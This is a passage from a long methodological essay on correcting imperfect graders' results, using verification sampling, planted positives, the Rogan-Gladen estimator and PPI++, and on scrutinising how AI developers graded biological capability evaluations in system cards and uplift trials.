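The last column divides the number of true cases by the prevalence, and it shows why enrichment is worthwhile. *What is the significance of a new breast mass in women* uses the same calculation. It required 73 cancers, and therefore 365 participants, because a fifth of the referred women had cancer. *Training of Field-Workers for Rapid Assessment of Scabies Prevalence*, a study of non-expert graders in Mozambique, needed at least 192 people at a prevalence of 25%, or about 48 cases. Guidance on tests for an enzyme deficiency, *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, is slightly more cautious and recommends 264 cases instead of 246.

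The formula works for specificity too, with negatives in place of true cases. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within one point takes about 750 negatives. Specificity matters most when evaluators correct a low rate, so it is worth measuring precisely even when it already looks excellent.

Every estimate should come with its counts and a confidence interval. If a grader finds 12 of 15 true cases, the estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from 55% to 93%.

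### When experts review only the flagged answers

Evaluators who skip the calibration study and have experts check only the positive grades can't estimate sensitivity, because the experts never see the cases the graders missed. In the running example, the experts would confirm 47 of the 85 flagged answers, but sensitivity could be anywhere from 2%, if all of the other 1,915 answers were true cases, to 100%, if none were.

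Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* explains that it also occurs when experts check a smaller share of the negatives than of the positives, and that the raw counts then overstate sensitivity and understate specificity. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

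Having experts also read a random sample of the unflagged answers fixes this problem. Suppose they read all 85 flagged answers and 200 of the 1,915 unflagged ones. The 200 will contain five or six true cases on average. Pooling all 285 answers without weighting them would give a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of 84%. But each unflagged answer in the sample represents 1,915 / 200, or about 9.6, in the full set. Five misses in the sample therefore give an estimate of 48 in the full set, and six give 57. The true number is 53. The estimated sensitivity is then 50% or 45%, close to the actual 47%.

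The sensitivity estimate is weak because it depends on a small number of misses. By chance, the sample could easily contain anywhere from 2 to 10, and the estimate would range from 71% down to 33%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows the same problem in a hypothetical cancer-screening study of 500 patients. The corrected sensitivity was 57% with five misses among 40 checked negatives, 77% with two, and 87% with one.

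They also give two real examples. In a study of 435 women, a self-collected swab for the virus that causes cervical cancer had a reported sensitivity of 100% after correction. No woman with a negative swab was found to have the disease, but only 122 of the 435 women had undergone the definitive examination. A single miss would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%. A much larger study of heart scans had 32 misses and a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would have risen only to 68% with 25 misses and fallen only to 62% with 40.

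In the running example, experts would have to read about 1,080 randomly chosen unflagged answers to find about 30 misses. Using the graders' scores to choose which answers to read reduces the work. In the invented scores used earlier to set the cut-off, 142 of the unflagged answers had four points, 281 had three, 487 had two, and 1,005 had fewer. If experts read 50 answers from each group instead of 200 at random, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 21 to 15. The estimate then has to weight each miss by the size of its group, so a miss among the four-point answers counts as 2.8 misses and one in the lowest group counts as 20.

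The same standard should apply to flagged and unflagged answers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results had the definitive X-ray examination of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers used follow-up as the reference instead. An evaluator would make the same mistake by sending flagged answers to a panel of three specialists and having one specialist skim the rest. That specialist would probably miss some of the same true cases as the graders, which would make the graders look more sensitive than they are.

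### Planted positives

Graders' accuracy can change after the calibration study. People get tired or develop shortcuts, and a company may update the language model behind an autograder. Evaluators can check for this by mixing expert-confirmed true cases in with the ordinary answers and counting how many the graders find. They have to leave these added cases out when they calculate the evaluated model's results.

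A few planted answers per batch won't reliably show whether a grader's sensitivity has changed. A grader with a steady sensitivity of 47% will usually find between 5 and 14 of 20 planted answers, so a batch with 6 hits could be bad luck or a real fall to 30%. Pooling five batches makes the difference clearer, because the same grader is unlikely to find only 30 of 100 by chance.

Planted positives don't measure false alarms, but an evaluator whose experts reread all flagged answers can monitor those directly. If the experts reject 38 flagged answers in one batch of 2,000 answers and 80 in the next batch of the same size, specificity has probably fallen from 98% to about 96%.

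Artificial cases are better at showing change than at measuring sensitivity. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* reviews evidence on this from a laboratory test in which researchers gave volunteers known doses of drugs and police officers trained to recognise drug influence assessed them. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the officers were less accurate at the lower dose. The headline results came from doses three and six times the usual prescription, so they overstated how well officers would recognise milder cases.

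Planted answers can mislead in the same way if specialists write unusually clear ones. If their style differs from the evaluated model's, graders may also recognise them and take extra care. A good set of plants mixes real answers that graders missed in the calibration study with some that they found. The hit rate on these plants won't equal the graders' sensitivity on ordinary answers, but a drop in it is still a warning that their sensitivity may have fallen.

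### Correcting the observed rate

Once the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity, correcting the share of positive grades takes a little algebra. It starts from the relation described earlier:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

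and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if there were no true cases. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one who flags true cases and other answers equally often. When J is 0, the formula has no solution because the grades contain no information about the true rate.

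In the running example, the observed rate of 4.25% becomes (0.0425 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.47 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.45, or 5.0%, which is the true rate. But if the evaluator had measured the specificity as 96% instead of 98%, the corrected rate would have been 0.0025 / 0.43, or 0.6%. The table shows the corrected rate for other combinations.

| Assumed specificity | Sensitivity 37% | Sensitivity 47% | Sensitivity 57% |
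|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 98% | 6.4% | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 97% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 96% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

An error of one point in specificity distorts the corrected rate here more than an error of ten points in sensitivity. Almost half of the flagged answers are false alarms, so a small error in estimating their number greatly changes the estimated number of true cases. At a specificity of 95%, the corrected rate would be −1.8%, which is impossible. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, note that the estimator often produces negative rates. A negative rate usually means that the assumed specificity is too low for these answers or that chance has produced unusually few positives.

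The problem largely disappears when true cases are common. If the true rate were 40%, this grader would flag 20% of the answers, and the correction would return 40% using the right specificity and 37% using a specificity of 96%.

*Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) reanalyzed an antibody survey that had this problem, conducted in Santa Clara County, California, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In the survey, 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. The researchers had also tried the test on 401 samples known to be negative, and 2 came out positive. Two errors in 401 are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 1.8%, which is enough to explain every positive result in the survey. The reanalysis found that the survey was inconclusive about how many people had been infected, and that the test's sensitivity hardly mattered as long as it was between 80% and 95%.

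The survey team had reweighted its sample to match the county's population, which nearly doubled the effective number of positives. Even with that higher count, *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) estimated the infection rate at 1.89%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 3.51%.

In another example, the corrected rate depends on a single person in the validation study. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected the results of a rapid HIV test among pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of 225 tested positive, or 5.3%. They estimated specificity from a validation study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that false positive, it would have been 5.7%, and with a second one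 it would have been negative.

Correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't identify the individual answers that the grader missed. In the running example, 53 of the 1,915 unflagged answers are true cases, but the formula doesn't show which ones.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate inherits the uncertainty of three measurements. Let *o* be the observed rate among *n* answers, *t* the corrected rate, and *s* and *c* the sensitivity and specificity measured on *m*₁ true cases and *m*₀ other answers. Lee and colleagues derive the squared standard error as

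[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ ] / (*s* + *c* − 1)²

To calculate the confidence interval, they add one success and one failure to each calibration count, add about two of each to the main sample, and shift the interval's centre slightly. These adjustments help when the counts are small. In their simulations, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

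The table shows their interval applied to the running example, assuming the calibration set exactly reproduces the grader's 47% sensitivity and 98% specificity.

| True cases in the calibration set | Other answers in the calibration set | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0% to 10.5% |
| 400 | 100 | 0% to 10.5% |
| 100 | 400 | 0.9% to 8.5% |
| 100 | 1,900 | 2.5% to 7.8% |

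Adding 300 true cases changes nothing, whereas adding 300 negatives shortens the interval noticeably. When true cases are rare, *t*² is tiny and the uncertainty about sensitivity hardly counts. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of expert labels:

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1/*o* − 1) × √[(1 − *c*) / (1 − *s*)]

The evaluator estimates *s* and *c* from a small pilot, for example ten answers of each kind. In the running example, the rule gives 4.4 negatives for every true case. Lee and colleagues derived the rule for graders whose sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. The exact optimum for this grader is 5.3, but the difference barely affects the interval. The rule minimises the uncertainty of the corrected rate, so an evaluator who also wants to know the sensitivity still needs the 61 or more true cases calculated above.

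These intervals are wide for the amount of expert work they require. If experts instead graded a random sample of 500 of the model's answers, without using the grader's scores, they would estimate the true rate at about 5%, give or take 2 points. The corrected estimate in the third row also uses 500 expert labels, but its interval is almost twice as wide.

Lee and colleagues examine when the corrected grades are more precise than the experts' labels alone. Their condition implies that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both, even with an unlimited supply of graded answers. The grader in the running example falls well short of meeting this condition. None of the seven autograders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

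### Prediction-powered inference

Experts and graders can also be combined without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, experts label a random sample of the same answers, and the evaluator adds the average difference between experts and grader to the grader's overall rate:

true rate = grader's rate on all answers + (experts' rate − grader's rate) on the labelled sample

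In a typical sample of 200 from the running example, the experts mark 5% as positive and the grader marks 4.25%. Adding the difference of 0.75 percentage points to the grader's overall rate of 4.25% gives a corrected rate of 5%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' rate and adjusts it by the amount by which the sample looks unusual to the grader:

true rate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all answers − grader's rate on the sample)

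The evaluator chooses the weight λ that minimizes the variance. A useless grader gets a weight of zero, which leaves only the experts' estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no grades, PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be in large samples. They also prove that even the simple version is never less precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

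They tested the methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, using the human votes in place of expert labels and 10% of the data as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. The Rogan-Gladen estimator's intervals were almost useless because they were 76 to 96 points wide.

Their simulations covered only true rates from 10% to 90%, but their formulas can be applied to the running example. The table assumes 200 randomly chosen answers with expert labels and 2,000 other graded answers. The margins are approximate because only about 10 of the 200 are true cases.

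| Method | 95% margin around the true 5% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±5.8 points |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | ±3.1 points |
| Experts' labels alone | ±3.0 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.48) | ±2.7 points |

For a grader who misses half the cases, even the best method improves only slightly on the experts' labels alone. Graders are more useful for choosing which answers the experts should read. In the running example, if experts checked all 85 flagged answers and 50 from each of the four lower score groups, 285 in total, they would estimate the rate to within about 1.5 points. If they read 285 answers chosen at random, they would estimate it to within about 2.3 points.

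Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference requires the labelled sample to have the same prevalence as the answers under evaluation. An enriched set doesn't meet this requirement. If half of the labelled answers were true cases, the experts would mark 50% as positive and the grader 24.5%. Adding that difference of 25.5 points to the grader's 4.25% on the answers under evaluation would give an estimate of about 30% instead of 5%. The Rogan-Gladen estimator remains correct, because enrichment alone doesn't change sensitivity or specificity. An evaluator with a random sample should therefore use PPI++, and one with an enriched set should use Rogan-Gladen or weight the labelled answers to undo the enrichment.

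### Calibration on one model applied to another

New models appear every few months, so evaluators will want to calibrate their graders once and reuse the result. The Rogan-Gladen estimator allows this if the graders' sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when they differ between models.

Two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark. An autograder saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler calibrated the autograder on Qwen's answers and used the result to correct both models' scores. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the autograder, the estimates were as follows.

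| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected grades | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion much worse, and its confidence interval excluded the truth by a wide margin. The autograder had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so a correction based on Qwen couldn't account for the good answers it had rejected from Gemma. Fiedler shows that in large samples the resulting error in the new model's corrected rate is

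[ true rate × (change in sensitivity) − (1 − true rate) × (change in specificity) ] / J

where the changes run from the calibration model to the new one, and J is the autograder's value on the calibration model. A small J magnifies any mismatch. It was 0.38 for Qwen's biology answers, so a fall of 24 points in sensitivity was enough to make Gemma's accuracy look more than 40 points too low.

The biology result is an extreme case, and the corrected estimates were less distorted in mathematics, law and engineering. The test may also exaggerate the autograder's errors, because the autograder graded the reasoning while the reference was the answer key. If a model reached the right option by weak reasoning, the reference would count it as correct, and an autograder that rejected the reasoning would be counted as missing a correct answer.

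Still, the same thing could easily happen in a capability evaluation. Suppose the grader from the running example has a sensitivity of 47% for an older model, 30% of whose answers are true cases. A newer model has a true rate of 40%, but it often uses methods that the rubric doesn't list, so the grader's sensitivity falls to 35%. The corrected rates would be 30% for the old model and 29% for the new one, so they wouldn't show the increase in capability.

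Evaluators should therefore have experts label some answers from each new model and report sensitivity and specificity separately for each. A small check can't prove that the rates are the same. With 61 true cases per model and a sensitivity near 80%, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity is about 14 points. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the data were compatible with the two models having equal J, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were practically tied. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models, rather than searching for the method that gives the most convenient answer.

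If the graders' accuracy depends on a visible feature of the answers, an evaluator can group the answers by that feature and calibrate within each group. For example, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and then combining the scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows an autograder's error rates to differ between groups of answers. However, each group needs its own true cases and negatives, so the number of expert labels grows quickly.

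A calibration may not carry over to another subject either. According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), earlier studies of autograders' confidence had not tested whether an adjustment fitted on one task works on another.

Changing an autograder's prompt can change which kinds of errors it makes, even if its accuracy barely changes. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy was 96.6% with a basic prompt and 96.0% with the most detailed one. But the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81% to 52%, which implies that the number of overly strict errors roughly tripled, from 76 to 226. After changing the prompt, the evaluator can measure the autograder's errors again by rerunning it on the existing calibration answers, without new expert labels. When a new model is evaluated, experts have to grade a sample of its answers.

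## Checking the grading in published biological capability evaluations

Most people who rely on a capability evaluation never see the answers or the calibration set. They have to judge whether the grading supports the conclusion from a few paragraphs in a system card, the report that a developer publishes about a new model. The grading errors that could undermine a conclusion that the model lacks a hazardous capability differ from those that could undermine a conclusion that it has one.

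### Claims of absence and claims of presence

Suppose graders mark none of 60 answers as positive. If they detect every answer that shows the capability, the model could still show it in up to 4.9% of its answers, at 95% confidence. That limit rises to about 10% if graders detect only 47% of such answers, and to 49% if they detect only 10%. Specificity hardly matters here, because there are no positive grades that could be wrong.

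Suppose the graders mark one of the 60 answers as positive, and the developer concludes that the model has the capability. With a specificity of 98%, a model that never shows the capability would still get at least one positive grade 70% of the time. An expert can check whether the grade is correct by rereading that one answer.

A claim that a model lacks a capability depends on the graders' sensitivity, while a claim that it has the capability depends on their specificity. Absence is harder to support, because the developer needs responses confirmed to show the capability in order to demonstrate that the graders would have noticed them. Even good grading can't establish absence if the model refused to answer or the testers prompted it badly.

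Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 separates "rule-out" evaluations, in which a low score shows that a model falls below a threshold, from harder "rule-in" evaluations, in which a high score shows that it has crossed one. Two long virology tasks had both kinds of threshold. A score below 50% would rule the capability out, and a score above 80% would rule it in. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic correctly described it as below the rule-in threshold, but both scores were also above the rule-out threshold, so these tasks did not show that the capability was absent.

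### What the STREAM standard asks about grading

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, refined with comments from 23 outside experts. The standard has 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. The table summarises the criteria most relevant to grading.

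| Subject | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the scores | whether a score could be strong evidence that the capability is present or absent | the score ranges that would show this, the reasons for them, and whether the evaluators set them before testing |
| Rubric | the writers' qualifications and affiliation | whether anyone checked the rubric, and how |
| Human graders | their qualifications and affiliation | their number, recruitment and any training |
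| Human grading process | the content of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | the number of independent graders per item, and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between graders | whether it was high | a statistic such as kappa |
| Autograder | the underlying model | any modifications to it |
| Autograding process | the instructions, the rubric and how the autograder judged answers | an example prompt, and whether the score combined several grades |
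| Validation of the autograder | whether the evaluators compared it with experts, with another autograder or with nothing, and who the experts were | an agreement statistic, and whether the comparison covered all items or some |

The information has to be in the report itself. If a developer describes its graders only in a blog post, the system card gets no credit for it. Developers may leave out sensitive details without losing credit if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party confirms the relevant point in the report.

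An evaluation can earn full credit even if its grading was inaccurate. McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess only the reporting, and that a badly flawed evaluation can comply. None of the grading criteria requires developers to report sensitivity or specificity. A developer that never validated its autograder can earn full credit on the autograder criterion by briefly explaining why it didn't.

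In their model answer for validating an autograder, three microbiologists grade a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and the average correlation between their grades and the autograder's is about 0.8. The correlation doesn't show how many true cases the sample contained or how many of them the autograder found. The average errors in the BioTAQ pilot don't show this either.

STREAM also recommends reporting a model's maximum score as well as its mean, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. That is sensible, but when graders make mistakes, the highest of many scores is the one most likely to be too high. An expert should confirm the highest-scoring answer before anyone treats it as evidence of a capability.

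### Who graded Anthropic's acquisition trial

Anthropic's 2025 system card describes an uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders scored the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

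| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the capability, and released the model with stricter safeguards.

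According to the card, the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute repeats this in a comparison of seven developers. Anthropic's later post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the graders as "biodefense experts". The descriptions are compatible, since Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience also tested the models in long conversations, but Anthropic doesn't state whether those staff graded the plans.

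STREAM was written for benchmarks and came out after this system card, so scoring the trial against it would be unfair. STREAM's criteria are still a good guide to what readers would want to know.

| Question | What the card's section on the trial discloses |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the rubric? | apparently Deloitte, since Anthropic refers to "Deloitte's updated rubric" |
| Did anyone else check the rubric? | not stated |
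| Who graded the plans? | Deloitte, with no qualifications or number of graders |
| Did the graders know which group had written a plan? | not stated |
| How many people graded each plan? | not stated |
| How far did the graders agree? | not stated |
| Which results would matter? | ratios of 2.8 and 5, attributed to a threat analysis |

Blinding matters more than usual in this trial because a grader who knows that a plan's writer had access to Claude may expect the plan to be good, or may look harder for mistakes typical of AI. Removing the group label might not be enough, because graders can often recognise a chatbot's prose.

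The missing agreement figure also matters because Anthropic had doubts about human grading elsewhere in the same card. On a test of 33 questions about biological weapons, external experts graded the answers with a separate rubric for each question. Both Claude models beat the human experts on 17 questions, and the threshold for concern was 27. Anthropic cautioned that this test had low scoring reliability because people graded it, but gave no such warning about the trial. If a model had really beaten the experts on 27 questions, the graders would have had to miss 10 of those 27 wins, or 37%, and make no mistakes in the model's favour to reach a score of 17. That would be a large error, but the nurses in the ten-unit delirium study missed more than half of their cases.

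Deloitte rescored the earlier trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its updated rubric, which gave a ratio of 1.53. Rescoring is good practice because a change in the rubric could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model.

### How the trial's scores and critical failures can mislead

A ratio reacts to grading errors differently from a pass mark. Suppose a plan's score is the share of equally weighted criteria that it meets, and the graders treat all groups alike. If they overlook some of the criteria that plans meet, every average shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. But if they give credit for criteria that plans don't meet, the low control score rises more than the high one, and the ratio falls. Let *f* be the share of unmet criteria that wrongly get credit. The true ratio for Opus 4 is then

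(0.63 − *f*) / (0.25 − *f*)

If *f* is 4%, the true ratio is 2.8, the highest that Anthropic considered acceptable. If *f* is 10%, the ratio is 3.5. In this trial, a claim that the capability was absent would therefore have depended on the graders' specificity for single criteria, although such a claim usually depends on sensitivity. Four per cent is a small error rate for judging complicated plans, so Anthropic was right to be cautious.

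The trial was also small. The section doesn't define the figures after the ± signs. If they are standard deviations among nine people per group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If they are standard errors or 95% margins, the interval is wider.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) noticed that the upper threshold, five times the control group's 25%, required a score of 125%. If 100% is the highest possible score, the ratio could not have exceeded 4, and no result could have ruled the capability in. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but did not define the term. Ho and Berg guess that it means the gain divided by the score with Claude. If so, this threshold is equivalent to the fivefold one (1 − 1/5 = 0.8) and equally unreachable.

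The card also reports that every participant's plan had critical failures. Anthropic's later post adds that people with Claude, especially Opus 4, made substantially fewer of them than the control group. The card charts these failures but doesn't define them or explain how they affect the score. A critical failure evidently didn't reduce a plan's score to zero, or the averages would all have been zero. Opus 4 helped a great deal as measured by average score, but if one critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, nobody in any group succeeded.

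The second summary is reassuring only if graders rarely report failures that aren't there. Suppose a plan can fail at 20 points, and graders wrongly report a critical failure at each point 5% of the time, independently. They would report at least one critical failure in 64% of flawless plans. A developer could remove this doubt with little extra work by having a second specialist, who hasn't seen the first grades, confirm one failure in each plan.

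### Why developers disclose so little

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some of this information. A rubric for a weapons plan is close to a list of the steps that matter, and a reader could learn what to avoid from examples of critical failures. Anthropic therefore keeps some thresholds and results out of its card, but shares the full assessment with outside partners who test its models. Under STREAM, these omissions are acceptable only if one of the partners confirms in the card that the grading was sound, and the section on the trial contains no such confirmation.

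Ho and Berg accept that secrecy is partly justified but doubt that it fully explains the missing information, because developers also omit harmless details, such as the range of possible scores. Other harmless omissions include the number of graders, whether they were blind, and how many true cases they found in a calibration set. Ho and Berg also point out that a developer has an incentive to test too little or understate its model's capability, since a worrying result brings extra safety work. McCaslin and colleagues mention a more ordinary cause, that several teams often produce these reports together under severe time pressure.

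Ho and Berg compared eight developers in June 2025. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models. People graded one of OpenAI's four. Another used an autograder that the company had repeatedly revised with expert feedback, so measuring its accuracy would require new answers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not state a clear threshold for any single test. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

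They conclude that these evaluations don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. A low score on a benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is hard to interpret because the tests leave out much of what makes the real work difficult. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4, since the evidence made the risk plausible and couldn't rule it out.

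### Claims in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic no longer tries to show that its strongest models would give an amateur little help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, it came to the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), partly because Opus 5.5 still had several weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1.

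If the CB-1 judgement is a false alarm, safeguards block some legitimate biologists unnecessarily. The CB-2 judgement is a claim of absence, so it depends on whether the graders would recognise expert-level work if a model produced it. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticises how much it depends on the subjective judgement of a few people. There may have been fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The review also found no sign that any third party had checked the CB-2 claim.

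In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card gives some of the graders' scores. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main ones in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Teams wrote reports with the model's help, and no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model has probably not reached CB-2, but he asks what number would have changed Anthropic's mind.

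His question applies to both figures. Readers can't rule anything out from a feasibility score of 3 until they know which score would have counted as a pass and how the graders score ideas that really are feasible. New ideas are hard to judge, and a cautious expert might give 3 out of 10 to a project that would work. Anthropic could test this with planted positives. Specialists would describe harmless projects that have already succeeded but that the graders don't know about, using the same format as the other reports. The low scores would be weak evidence that the model lacks the capability if these projects also scored around 3, and much stronger evidence if they scored 8.

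### From a good plan to a working experiment

Even graders who agreed perfectly with the experts would only reproduce the experts' opinion of a text, which does not show whether a person could carry out the work. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in a randomized laboratory trial. Among novices who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

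In the acquisition trial, by contrast, access to Opus 4 raised the average score of a written plan from 25% to 63%. This difference doesn't prove that the plans' graders were wrong, because the two trials had different participants and tasks. A novice with excellent instructions can also fail in a laboratory for lack of manual skill, which writing a plan doesn't require.

So few people in either group of the laboratory trial finished that the completion rates could easily hide a modest benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is not evidence that models from late 2026 provide no benefit. A pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024 had the opposite problem. It found no benefit from Claude among eight people doing basic laboratory work, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. A trial can measure a model's help only if some people fail the tasks without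 the model and some succeed with it.

Ho and Berg add that even a good laboratory trial may overstate the danger if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, or understate it if participants have less time or determination than an attacker. A report that relies on written plans should therefore make claims only about planning.

### Questions to ask of any report

1. Does the developer claim that the capability is absent, that it is present, or only that it can't be ruled out?
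2. Which score would have led to a different conclusion, was it possible to reach, and did the developer choose it before testing?
3. Who wrote the rubric, who applied it, how many people graded each answer, and did they know where the answer came from?
4. If the claim is absence, how many confirmed true cases did the graders see, and how many did they find?
5. If the claim is presence, did an expert confirm the positive grades?
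6. Did experts also read some of the answers that the graders had marked negative?
7. Do the accuracy figures come from this model's answers, with the same rubric and the same graders?
8. What has the developer withheld, and has a named outside party seen it and vouched for the grading?
9. Did anyone try to carry out the work, or does the evidence consist only of written answers?
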